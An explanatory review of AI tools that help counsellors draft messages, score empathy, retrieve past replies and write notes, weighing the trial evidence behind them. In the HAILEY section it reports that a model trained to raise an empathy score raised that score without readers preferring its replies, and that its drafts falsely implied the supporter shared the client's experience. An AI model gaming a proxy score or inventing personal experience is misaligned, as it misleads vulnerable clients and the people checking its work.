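# AI-assisted counselling: what the evidence shows and who is responsible for errors

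## What does AI do when it assists a counsellor?

AI-assisted counselling is emotional support or therapy that a person gives with help from software. The software may draft a reply, suggest a phrase, write up a session or warn that a client could be at risk of suicide. Most of the newer tools run on a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to write responses to the text it receives. Here, "counsellor" means anyone who gives the support, from a licensed psychologist to a trained volunteer on a crisis line, and "client" means anyone who receives it.

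A therapy chatbot, by contrast, answers the client directly. Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist’s toolkit*, call such chatbots "substitutive" AI and contrast them with copilots, whose output a psychologist reviews before using it. They favour copilots, in part because the psychologist stays responsible for the decision. A responsible reviewer may still be too busy to catch the software's mistakes, and that risk depends largely on who the reviewer is and where they work.

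### Four settings

Online peer supporters have no clinical training, but many have lived through problems like their clients'. Platforms such as TalkLife and 7 Cups connect them with clients by text. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) describes very uneven preparation among peer supporters. The United States certifies peer support specialists and Australia employs peer workers in clinical services, but many online platforms have no standard training and no supervisors. Clients on the same platform can range from people who have had a bad day to people in acute danger. Supporters also have fewer signs of distress to judge by, because text lacks tone of voice and facial expression.

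Crisis lines often use volunteers too, under much tighter organisation. Sahar, a chat line for Hebrew and Arabic speakers focused on suicide prevention, handles more than 50,000 chats a year. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how it works. Volunteers must be over 24 and complete special training under licensed clinicians. On every shift, therapists monitor the conversations and give advice. After each chat, the volunteer writes a summary and records the client's suicide risk as none, general or immediate, where immediate means that the person might act at any moment. Volunteers marked about 17% of some 30,000 Hebrew chats as carrying suicide risk. Crisis volunteers often have several conversations open at once.

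In written counselling, a therapist and a client exchange messages over days or weeks. The best-known form is internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that targets unhelpful thoughts and habits. The client works through online modules, and a therapist often sends written feedback once a week. Such services usually assess people before admitting them, so fewer clients are in immediate danger. The therapist also has time to reread a reply before sending it, but a message that shows a client getting worse can sit unread for days.

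In licensed therapy, AI helps mainly with notes, letters and treatment plans rather than with the conversation itself. Therapy takes place mostly in live sessions, in person or by video. The therapist has a degree and has completed supervised practice, may know the client for months or years, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. Unlike at Sahar, where therapists listen in, nobody else follows the session as it happens, and supervision generally comes afterwards.

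A peer supporter with a weekend's training probably has the most to gain from a well-phrased AI draft, but is also the least able to see what is wrong with a bad one.

### Kinds of tool

Products differ most in what they put in front of the counsellor, and that largely determines how a mistake travels.

| What the tool hands over | What the counsellor does with it | What an unnoticed error does |
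|---|---|---|
| A whole draft reply | Sends, edits or discards it | The client reads it as the counsellor's own words |
| A suggested phrase | Works it into a reply | The tone shifts, or a point drops out of a mostly human message |
| A retrieved example or resource | Adapts it or passes it on | The client gets a dead link, or advice that suited someone else |
| A case summary or hypothesis | Plans treatment with it | Several later sessions head in the wrong direction |
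| A risk flag | Asks about danger, calls a supervisor | A client in danger gets no extra attention, or a false alarm takes it from someone else |
| A session note | Corrects and signs it | The error enters the record, and later clinicians rely on it |
| Feedback after practice | Changes how they work next time | A bad habit reaches every future client |

CARE, the system that Astrin and colleagues built from Sahar's chats, proposes the counsellor's whole next message. Sim and colleagues built a system for peer supporters that offers three kinds of suggestions: empathic replies, informational or emotional support, and motivational interviewing (a method that draws out a person's own reasons for change). The supporter can rephrase, combine or ignore these suggestions. The system also includes a simulated distressed client, so supporters can practise without a real client.

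Other tools look up information. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues) matches a client's needs against more than 1,300 vetted local resources, and *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026) answers a therapist's clinical questions with cited passages from manuals and textbooks. Psypilot, a product presented by Roca and colleagues, also analyses the case. It combines questionnaire scores with clinical guidelines and any session notes the clinician supplies, then drafts an analysis for the psychologist to verify.

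Note-taking tools record a session, transcribe it and write it up. For *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, Johnson (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians, half of whom described using AI this way. They liked being able to listen without memorising details, but participants also warned that the notes could add things that didn't happen, or omit or distort things that did. Few clients see the note or the working hypothesis, so they are less likely to catch an error there than in a message sent to them.

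### How many practitioners use it

Recent estimates of how many therapists use generative AI (software that produces new text or other content) at work range from under a third to more than half, depending heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy Practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 licensed professionals in 30 countries and found that 54.6% had used at least one such tool in psychotherapy practice. Of these, 84.7% had used ChatGPT. Treatment planning was the most common clinical purpose, at 41.9%, just ahead of administration. About 81% of all respondents had received no professional training in AI.

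That figure includes anyone who had ever tried a tool. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) asked about frequency. They found that 30.5% of respondents used generative AI at work daily or weekly, while more than a third had never used it there. Respondents mostly wanted information and fact-checking, which is very different from having a model write messages to clients.

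Johnson's survey of 278 Australian clinicians gives the most detailed breakdown by task. Over the previous eight weeks, about half had used AI at least weekly to transcribe sessions, 29% for treatment planning and 23% for screening or triage questionnaires. About 27% said they used it at least weekly for "chatting directly with a client". This is the closest item to drafting replies, but it could equally describe a client talking to a chatbot.

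Psychiatrists seem more reserved, but the published figures conflict. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) covers more than 2,000 members in the United States and Canada. It reports that most do not use AI in practice and that 26% use it for clinical notes. The association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), an infographic on its member survey, puts note-taking at 20% and the share who have not used AI at only 40%. Note-taking is the most common use in both, but the exact share is unclear.

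All of these figures should be discounted somewhat, because people with an interest in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Johnson recruited partly through social media and offered a prize draw, while Blease and colleagues used professional networks and mailing lists. Their questionnaire was available only in English and German, according to a companion paper, *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*. The surveys recruited professionals, so they give no rate for the volunteers on crisis lines and peer platforms, for whom developers have built several of the drafting tools.

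### One message, step by step

Suppose a woman writing to a crisis chat mentions that she has lost her job and slept badly for weeks. Then she types, "I gave my dog to my neighbour today, so that's sorted. I'm just so tired." The counsellor is a volunteer with two other chats open and a drafting tool. Giving away a pet or treasured belongings can mean that a person is preparing to die, so a trained volunteer should ask directly about suicide.

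Before the model drafts any replies, the service and the developer (the body that builds the tool) write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that clients never see. CARE's prompt describes the model as "an empathetic and compassionate emotional support assistant" and sets out Sahar's values, including a non-judgmental manner. If a prompt asks for warmth but doesn't say when to raise suicide, the omission may affect every draft. A clinician can catch this by testing the prompt on difficult messages before the tool is used with clients.

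When the woman's message arrives, the software joins the prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. CARE includes the whole chat. A design that uses less computing power might include only the last few messages, so the model would not receive the earlier ones about her lost job and sleepless weeks. Even a complete transcript leaves out whatever she told the service last month, which only the counsellor, or a colleague with access to earlier records, can supply.

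The model then writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. This procedure doesn't check whether the reply is clinically right. Astrin and colleagues observe that general-purpose models tend to give generic reassurance or directive advice, so they trained CARE further on counsellors' real replies. In this case the draft reads: "It sounds like you've had an exhausting few weeks, and finding your dog a good home must have taken a lot out of you. What might help you get some rest tonight?"

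The message is kind. It reflects her feelings and ends with an open question, as the training manuals recommend, but it treats the most alarming thing she has said as a finished chore. A second program may score her words for suicide risk. If the score falls below the threshold, no flag appears, and the volunteer may take that to mean she is not at risk.

The volunteer now chooses whether to send, edit or discard the draft. Sending it takes a second. Editing it might mean keeping the first half and replacing the question with a direct one about whether she is thinking of ending her life. Discarding it means writing a new reply while two other people wait. This is usually the last chance for anyone to stop an error before the client reads it. The volunteer can also introduce a new error here, since someone in a hurry may cut the one useful question from a good draft.

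After that, the woman is the next person who could catch the mistake. She might write back that this isn't about sleep, or she might equally conclude that nobody has noticed and close the window. A therapist on duty could also step in if they happen to be reading this chat.

Finally, the system writes a log. A useful log keeps the draft, the message that went out, the time between the two, and the volunteer's choice. Psypilot, for example, logs system events so that reviewers can trace them afterwards. If a service stores only the sent message, nobody can later tell whether the volunteer or the model wrote the sentence about the dog. The log comes too late to help this client, but a supervisor who reads it can correct the prompt or talk to the volunteer. It can also spread the damage if a developer retrains the model on drafts that counsellors accepted, because this draft will be among them.

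### What the human check consists of

The arrangement in this example is called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. The definition requires only approval, so a volunteer who clicks "send" after one second meets it as fully as one who rereads the whole chat first.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount signs that it is wrong, threatens the check. Roca and colleagues warn that clinicians may rely too heavily on a tool that displays a numerical confidence score or has a label such as "evidence-based". The bias can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. For example, the tool drafts a suggestion that the woman take something to help her sleep, and the volunteer sends it. It can also lead to an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the AI did not flag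 it. This happens if the volunteer moves on because no warning appears beside the line about the dog.

A missed warning sign is not enough to prove automation bias, because a tired volunteer might have missed it without the software. To show that the tool caused the error, researchers have to compare people who receive a faulty suggestion with people who work unaided on the same message. Experiments on automation bias use comparisons of this sort.

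### Process measures and client outcomes

Independent raters might well have scored that draft higher for empathy than the blunt question that should have replaced it. Empathy ratings, response times and counts of open questions are process measures, which describe how the counsellor gave the support. A client outcome is what happened to the person afterwards, such as a change in depression score, an attempt at self-harm or a decision to drop out of treatment.

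A tool that helps the counsellor can also help the client. Astrin and colleagues point out that slow replies can lead people to leave a crisis chat, so a tool that saves time could plausibly keep some of them talking. But this link needs its own evidence, and it is easy to assume it without noticing, as happened with CARE's training data. The developers chose chats "with documented clinical success", meaning those in which the counsellor had rated their own effectiveness 4 or 5 out of 5. These scores may track real relief, since an experienced volunteer often has a fair sense of how a conversation went, but they don't directly measure whether the client was helped.

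Rating a message is more practical than measuring whether the client got better. A rating takes little effort and is available the same day, while measuring improvement requires consent, a way to reach the client again and a comparison group. Sahar's clients are anonymous and the system treats each chat as a single session, so researchers usually can't contact a client a month later.

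## Does AI help people write better supportive messages?

Most of the evidence consists of ratings, which generally favour messages written with AI help. *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, a randomised trial with 300 peer supporters from TalkLife. The trial found a modest rise in empathy. Its tool, HAILEY, suggests changes to replies that peer supporters have written.

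### How HAILEY suggests a phrase

A client writes, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day." The peer supporter types, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." A prompt above the text box offers help. If the supporter clicks it, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change with a click, reword it, ask for other suggestions or ignore them all.

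The suggestions come from PARTNER, a model that Sharma, Lin and colleagues adapted from GPT-2 in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021). GPT-2 is far smaller than today's language models. PARTNER processes the client's post and two sentences of the reply at a time. It then chooses whether to insert a sentence at one of three places, replace one of the two sentences, or stop. Unless it stops, it also writes the new sentence.

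To train it, the researchers first took highly empathic replies, cut out the most empathic sentences and taught the model to put them back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out edits and a formula scores each one. In the original version, the formula was:

reward = change in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

Fluency here means natural English, and coherence means that the new sentence fits the sentences around it. Specificity means that the reply suits this client's post in particular. Without the specificity term, the model could raise its score by adding "I understand how you feel" to every reply. The four terms use different units, so their weights don't show how much each one matters.

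### How the researchers scored empathy

The empathy term comes from a separate scoring model, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, had built earlier. It looks for three ways of expressing empathy and gives each 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 6. These are the researchers' examples for a client who is about to have an anxiety attack:

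| What the reply does | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts with emotion | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interprets the client's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explores what the client hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice or information scores zero. Trained annotators labelled about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies, and the model reproduced their labels with roughly 80% accuracy. It gave replies in 235,000 TalkLife exchanges an average score of 1.09 out of 6.

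### What the trial found

The trial assigned 139 people to write with HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Everyone received a short lesson on empathy, then answered ten real TalkLife posts on a copy of the platform's chat screen. No client saw the replies.

Replies from the HAILEY group scored 1.77 on average, 19.6% higher than the 1.48 for the others. The gain of 0.29 points is equivalent to about three replies in ten each moving up one level in one row of the table. This is a small effect by the usual conventions (Cohen's d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation). The statistical test treats the 3,000 replies as independent, although each person wrote ten of them, so the tiny p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

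Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They rated the HAILEY group's reply more empathic in 46.8% of pairs, the unassisted reply more empathic in 37.4%, and the two equally empathic in the rest.

People who found the task hard gained more. Among the 91 participants who said afterwards that writing the replies was challenging, those using the AI tool HAILEY scored 38.9% higher than the unassisted group (1.74 against 1.25). However, the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and the tool may have affected who called the task challenging. Experience of peer support is a more reliable guide because participants reported it before they started. Those with none gained 33.7%, against 12.5% for those with experience. HAILEY may also help with fatigue. Between the first five and last five replies, scores fell by 26% in the unassisted group and 5% in the HAILEY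 group.

The short lesson may have mattered as much as the software. Ordinary TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11, which is 0.37 points lower than the unassisted group's replies. Sharma and colleagues attribute this difference to the lesson and to the kind of person who volunteers for such a study. They argue that typical users could therefore benefit more than the trial suggests, which is plausible but untested.

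### Where the score and the readers disagree

The model that scored the trial had also supplied the reward in PARTNER's training. A tool trained to raise a score will probably raise it, even if readers notice no improvement. In the supplement to a preprint of the same title, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) report two comparisons that show the problem.

In one comparison, PARTNER wrote the replies alone. These scored 2.10, well above the 1.77 for people using HAILEY, but human raters preferred them only about as often (48.2% against 46.9%). In the other, 30 participants saw empathy scores for their own drafts instead of suggested phrases. Their replies had the highest average score of any group, 2.24, perhaps because people who can see a score can learn to write for it. Raters still preferred these replies less often than those written with HAILEY (37.9% against 47.8%).

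In the trial, collaboration between people and AI did better on authenticity than AI alone. Raters took 65% of the assisted replies for human writing, but only 36% of the AI's own. Tim Althoff, the trial's senior author, told the University of Washington's news service that collaboration "led to better outcomes than either one on their own", but the trial's supplement doesn't support this for empathy.

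The scale may also have led the model to write as if the supporter had shared the client's experience. A supporter can earn full marks for interpretation by describing a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks too. One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A supporter who clicked "Insert" without reading carefully could tell a client something untrue.

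For safety, the researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm, so the trial can't show whether HAILEY helps when a client is in danger. Their filter searched for set phrases such as "commit suicide", and it missed at least one post in which "cut" was spelled with spaces between the letters. It could also have missed a message about giving a dog to a neighbour, which can be a warning sign but contains no such phrase. The trial didn't measure client outcomes, though a Swedish trial of a different tool has since done so.

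Newer writing aids use stronger models, but the evidence for them is similar in kind. *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines HAILEY-style edits with a button that drafts a whole reply. In earlier tests of the underlying model, people preferred its revision to the original reply 82% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with HAILEY's much lower 46.8%, which covers everyone who had access to the tool, including the 22% or so who never opened it. Fifteen people who tried PeerPen said it made replying easier and gave them more confidence, though they wanted to keep authorship of what they sent.

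### Clinicians compare human and AI replies

Participants in the HAILEY trial spent about two minutes on each post. Therapists in internet-based CBT take much longer, and an AI draft has to be compared with what a trained person would have written. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, a Danish experiment published in August.

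The researchers invented five messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent and disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Four psychologists wrote the human replies. They could spend up to 30 minutes on each and took a median of 18. The AI replies came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers gave it the message, a summary of the treatment programme and some basic facts about the patient, and kept its first answer every time. Then 54 clinicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, rated the replies from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

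| Average rating (1–5) | AI reply | Human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Adherence to the treatment programme | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only the difference in empathy was clearly larger than chance would produce, and Lamm and colleagues consider even that too small to be meaningful. The close match is notable because the model was already two years old and had no special training for the task. But the study used only five messages. Having 54 raters makes the averages for these ten replies fairly precise, but different messages might have produced a different result. A translator also put the psychologists' Danish replies into English, which may have made them less warm.

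The raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their opinions of AI could therefore have influenced some of the ratings.

Thirty of the raters also left comments, which were less favourable to the AI than the scores. They described its replies as polished and well structured, but also as generic, impersonal and detached from what the patient had written. Some found the empathy excessive and the advice so unchallenging that it might reinforce a patient's avoidance. They found the human replies less tidy but more concrete, with a better balance between warmth and challenge. Lamm and colleagues note that people may be more likely to comment when they have a complaint, and that a single 1–5 scale may be too coarse to capture these faults. Helpfulness, where one would expect the faults to show, was the only dimension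 on which the human replies scored higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Independent evidence also indicates that the replies are generic. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke supportive messages down into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating and giving advice. One template, which opens with paraphrasing and validation, moves on to advice and information, and returns to reassurance, fitted 85% of the replies from Llama 3.1 70B, the model in the Danish experiment, and 40% of those by people with a background in psychology. Readers in the same study still rated the AI replies as more empathic. A client may well like one such message, but over a ten-week programme they might receive a message with the same outline every week, which no rater in either study experienced.

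A drafting tool could save some of the 18 minutes spent on each reply, but the experiment didn't test this. Nobody edited the AI replies, and a therapist would need time to read the draft, check it against the patient's history and correct it. Lamm and colleagues cite a study of drafted replies in general medical care that found no reduction in time per message.

### Is a more empathic message better support?

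There is a reasonable case that empathy helps clients. Psychotherapy research has repeatedly linked therapists' empathy to better results. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, a study of helpline calls, compared ratings of counsellors' empathy with callers' distress. On two of the three rating scales, higher empathy was linked to lower distress at the end of the call (correlations of −0.41 and −0.44), but not at the start. Empathy may have reduced callers' distress, or counsellors may have found it easier to sound warm with callers who were calming down.

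The link between empathy and patients' outcomes seems to depend on who judges the empathy. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' perceptions of empathy predicted the success of therapy better than ratings by therapists or observers. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reports that patients' and doctors' ratings of the doctor's empathy correlated only weakly (0.12). Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious afterwards, but the doctors' ratings were not linked to anxiety.

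Outside readers also tend to disagree with support seekers about how empathic a message is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared support seekers' ratings with those of other people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowdworkers reached 0.33 and trained experts 0.11. The HAILEY trial used a scoring model and other TalkLife users to judge replies, and the Danish experiment used clinicians. Neither study asked the person who had written for support, and in the Danish experiment no such person existed.

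Better scoring software won't close this gap by itself. The model in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) agreed fairly well with trained lay annotators, with agreement ranging from 0.60 for emotional reactions to 0.75 for interpretations. But the annotators weren't the clients either, so this agreement doesn't show whether the model's ratings match the clients' own.

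An empathy score can also fail to reflect what matters in the client's message. When Sharma and colleagues removed the client's post from their scoring model's input, its accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, although a measure that gives more weight to rare labels fell further. The model can apparently score most replies without the client's post. A draft that doesn't address a warning sign, like the one about the woman's dog, could therefore still score well.

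Questions generally attract fewer likes. On TalkLife, replies that strongly explored a client's feelings received 44% fewer likes than replies that didn't explore them, but 47% more answers. Gueorguieva and colleagues found questions in at most 11% of the replies from the first three models they tested. Yet questions may be a large part of what helps clients. In *Development of a measure quantifying helpful psychotherapy interventions*, clients' ratings of in-depth exploration correlated with their working alliance (the bond with the therapist and agreement on goals) at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for empathy and respect. If developers train a model on likes or votes, as PeerPen's developers partly did, the model may learn to ask even fewer questions.

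The case for challenging clients is strongest in CBT, where they often have to do what they have been avoiding. For example, a man with chronic pain might write that he has stopped walking to the shops because his legs ache afterwards. One reply tells him that this sounds exhausting and that it's fine to rest. Another also acknowledges the exhaustion, but asks him to try walking halfway on Tuesday and write down what happens. Many readers would find the first reply kinder, and any harm from it would show only weeks later, if he has stopped leaving the house. But a client who feels pushed before he feels understood may drop out, so the therapist has to judge when he is ready, and a rating of a single message can't measure that judgement.

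Silence is even harder to rate. In a session, a therapist may ask a painful question and then wait, because the client needs time to think and often goes on to say something important. The written equivalent is a very short reply, or none until the client writes again. Drafting tools are badly suited to this because they are designed to produce text. PARTNER can stop editing, but it gets no empathy reward for doing so. Waiting is not a safe default either, since a long pause in a crisis chat could feel like abandonment. Some counsellors delete the empathic sentences that an AI tool suggests, and in some cases the shorter message may be better.

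## What happens when working counsellors use these tools?

Unlike participants in the HAILEY trial and the Danish experiment, working counsellors have a client, often several, waiting for a reply, and they have to decide whether a tool is worth the interruption. Three field studies have looked at what counsellors do in that position. Most of the counsellors found something useful in their tool, but the only randomised trial of the three detected no gain in how well they felt they coped. None of the studies measured whether clients got better.

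| | Helpline 113, Netherlands | Vandrevala Foundation, India | CAIA, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of support | Suicide prevention chat | Crisis chat on WhatsApp | Email counselling |
| What the tool shows | Replies from similar past chats | A whole draft reply | Summaries, hypotheses and ideas for the next step |
| Counsellors studied | 48 | 108 in the message data, 56 in a survey | 34 |
| Clients | Real | Real | Students playing clients |
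| Comparison group | Yes, randomised | None | None |

### Replies borrowed from past chats

Chat counsellors at 113 Suicide Prevention, which runs the Dutch national helpline, sometimes don't know what to say when a conversation turns difficult, and a senior colleague isn't always free to help. In *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, Salmi (2021) tested a system that searches old chats for similar moments. Twenty-four interns, volunteers and trainees each answered three simulated chats, with two minutes per reply: one with the system, one with written advice from a senior counsellor and one with no help. On a scale from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful), they rated the senior's advice 1.46 and the search system −0.21, the same score as no help. They mostly copied the senior's advice with few changes. Under time pressure, counsellors seem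 to prefer instructions they can act on to examples they have to adapt.

The team then rebuilt the search with a stronger text model and tried it in live chats. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues published the resulting randomised trial in December 2024 as *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*.

When a counsellor asks for help, the software turns the current exchange into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares this list, *a*, with the stored list for each past exchange, *b*:

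similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are pictured as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The counsellor sees the five closest matches one at a time, each with the three messages that led up to it. Suppose a client writes that she can't tell her mother about her suicidal thoughts because it would break her. The tool might show what a colleague once wrote to a man who was hiding suicidal thoughts from his wife. Counsellors often searched in situations like this, where a client didn't want to confide in the people around them.

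Every suggestion is a message a counsellor has sent before, so the tool can't make up an answer, though the message may not suit the current client. The suggestions come from 3,816 chats that clients had rated positively, which is a better filter than CARE's use of counsellors' ratings of themselves. But clients rate whole chats, so clumsy replies from good conversations are included too. The researchers disabled copy and paste to encourage counsellors to rephrase what they found.

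The trial randomly assigned counsellors to work with or without the tool for up to ten shifts. After each shift, the counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift". This measures self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope.

The researchers had calculated that they needed 74 counsellors, but the final sample was 48 (27 with the tool, 21 without). Of the 40 who signed up first, 25 never filled in a questionnaire, so the team recruited 33 more at the meetings that open each shift. The 48 counsellors completed 167 questionnaires. They consulted the tool 188 times, a figure the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the number of rated shifts.

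Counsellors with the tool gave themselves an average of 7.54 and those without it 7.9, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36). A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect between about one point worse and half a point better, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The question was also a blunt measure, since a counsellor who consults the tool twice in a busy shift probably won't rate the whole shift differently as a result.

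The tool did not clearly save time either. Counsellors took 43.8 seconds to reply in chats where they used it and 47.3 seconds in other chats (p = 0.32). Chats with the tool lasted 66 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for the others. Salmi and colleagues suggest that counsellors turned to it in harder conversations. That may be right, but a longer chat also gives a counsellor more chances to use the tool.

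After excluding eight corrupted records, the researchers examined 180 searches. Only 64 of these, about a third, came at a point where a suggestion could inform the counsellor's next reply. Another 28 came at the very start or end of the chat. In the other 88, the counsellor had already replied, the client sent more before the counsellor could answer, or the counsellor searched twice with no change in the conversation. Of the 64 searches that could inform a reply, 53 (83%) returned something usable. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of those 53 cases, borrowed parts of one in 21 and wrote something different in 17.

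The 83% is a best case, since the figure over all 180 searches was 63%. Two of the researchers decided what counted as usable, and one of them, Salmi, had written the software. They also labelled whether the counsellor had used the suggestion, so they knew what the counsellor went on to write.

Salmi and colleagues think many of the badly timed searches were tests by counsellors who didn't yet trust the tool. Some of these searches may have been more sensible than the labels imply, since a counsellor who has just replied to a suicidal client might well want to see what colleagues wrote in the same position. Counsellors also searched often when they took over a chat from triage, the short first conversation that sorts incoming clients. They have to read what the client has already written at that point, and the researchers conclude that a summary might help them more.

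The search tool worked best on short, common messages. When a client told a long, personal story, it tended to find equally long messages, which took time to read and might not be relevant. The tool would therefore be least useful in unusual cases, when counsellors probably most need help.

### What counsellors cut from a draft

A tool that writes new text can respond to a story no previous client has told. The Vandrevala Foundation, which runs a free, 24-hour crisis line on WhatsApp in India, introduced a drafting tool in March 2025 and gave more than 200 counsellors access to it. A counsellor can request a draft at any point in a chat. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send, edit or discard it. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's first seven months of use.

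The researchers began with 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors who used the tool. To find the drafts that counsellors had rewritten, they compared each draft with the message sent, using a BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. They excluded messages scoring above 0.9 as practically unchanged, which left 27,778.

The other 70.5% appears to combine drafts that counsellors sent almost untouched with drafts they rejected outright, so it isn't the share they accepted. The counsellors relied heavily on the tool if most of these messages were nearly untouched drafts, but often found its drafts unsuitable if most were rejections. Pham and colleagues write that counsellors "frequently accepted" suggestions, but they don't report the share accepted.

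A language model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the edits into types, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand. One message could contain several types of edit.

| Change to the draft | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an expression of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an expression of empathy | 7.5% |

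In one example, a client feels blamed all the time. The draft reply contains sympathy, an offer to listen and a question about what the client would like to discuss next. The edited version keeps the sympathy and the offer but drops the question. When the researchers watched counsellors at work, some counsellors removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead, while others valued the questions.

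These edits seem to conflict with the finding by Gueorguieva and colleagues that language models rarely ask questions when they write supportive messages. The difference is probably because the tool follows the helpline's training guidelines for counsellors, which could easily lead it to end nearly every draft with a question. A client who has just described a bereavement may not want to be asked repeatedly what they would like to focus on. Repetition was also the complaint counsellors volunteered most often in the survey.

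Still, some questions are essential. The volunteer whose client had given away her dog needed to ask directly about suicide. The study's categories don't separate that question from "What would you like to focus on?", so we can't tell from the 55.0% whether the deletions made the messages better or worse.

The figures on empathy are also ambiguous. Counsellors cut empathic phrases more than four times as often as they added them, yet empathic wording was the benefit they mentioned most in their open answers (28.6%). One counsellor said that the tool "reminds me to bring in that empathy" when they speed up. A line such as "I can only imagine how hard this is" may well help the first time but become irritating when repeated. The counsellor can see the whole chat and remove the repeats.

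The study doesn't break these edits down by counsellor, so the percentages could largely reflect the habits of a few heavy users. By March 2026, some of the counsellors the researchers interviewed or observed had requested more than 10,000 drafts, and others fewer than 100. One of the heaviest users was a volunteer with less than six months' experience.

### Praise in the survey, doubts in the interviews

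Of 56 survey respondents, 98.2% rated the tool helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3% said they would probably keep using it. Most agreed that it helped them frame sentences (83.9%), made them more efficient (80.4%) and reduced their stress (78.6%). Fewer (53.6%) agreed that working with the tool fitted their approach to counselling, the lowest level of agreement in the survey.

The way the researchers chose respondents probably raised these scores. They sent the survey only to the 69 counsellors who had used the tool for at least a month, which excluded anyone who tried it and gave up within days. The helpline's leadership also helped with recruitment, which could have discouraged volunteers from answering frankly. The survey went out in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, which was too early to measure long-term effects.

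The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, deliberately including people who rarely or never used the tool. The interviewees raised far more doubts than the survey respondents. Ninety per cent worried about authenticity, compared with 10.7% in the survey. "They're still not my sentences," one said. More than half feared losing skills, and 70% described using the tool less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) found that clients at the same helpline had also asked this in earlier chats, when no AI was involved.

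Much of the gap between 90% and 10.7% comes from how the data were collected and coded. The survey figure includes only people who brought up authenticity unprompted in a text box, while an interviewer has up to an hour to explore the subject. The researchers also counted a theme for an interviewee if just one of three coders had marked it. The true level of concern among regular users probably lies between the two figures.

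The interviews show more clearly how the tool helps. Several counsellors handle more than one chat at once and read long accounts of trauma in each. One said that requesting a draft "gives a moment to think". Others used the tool to make sense of a message in broken English, or to get an English reply when the client had written in Hindi. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees also described drafts that pointed out something they had missed, which matters because a tired counsellor's oversights can harm clients too. In one chat, the draft drew attention to the absence of the client's husband, and the counsellor's "whole perspective changed".

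But counsellors also complained that the tool overlooked context, mixed up details when they had several cases open, or suggested coping techniques before the client had finished explaining the problem. The study includes no count of how often the tool caught or missed details, so it's unclear which happened more.

### Suicide cases divide the counsellors

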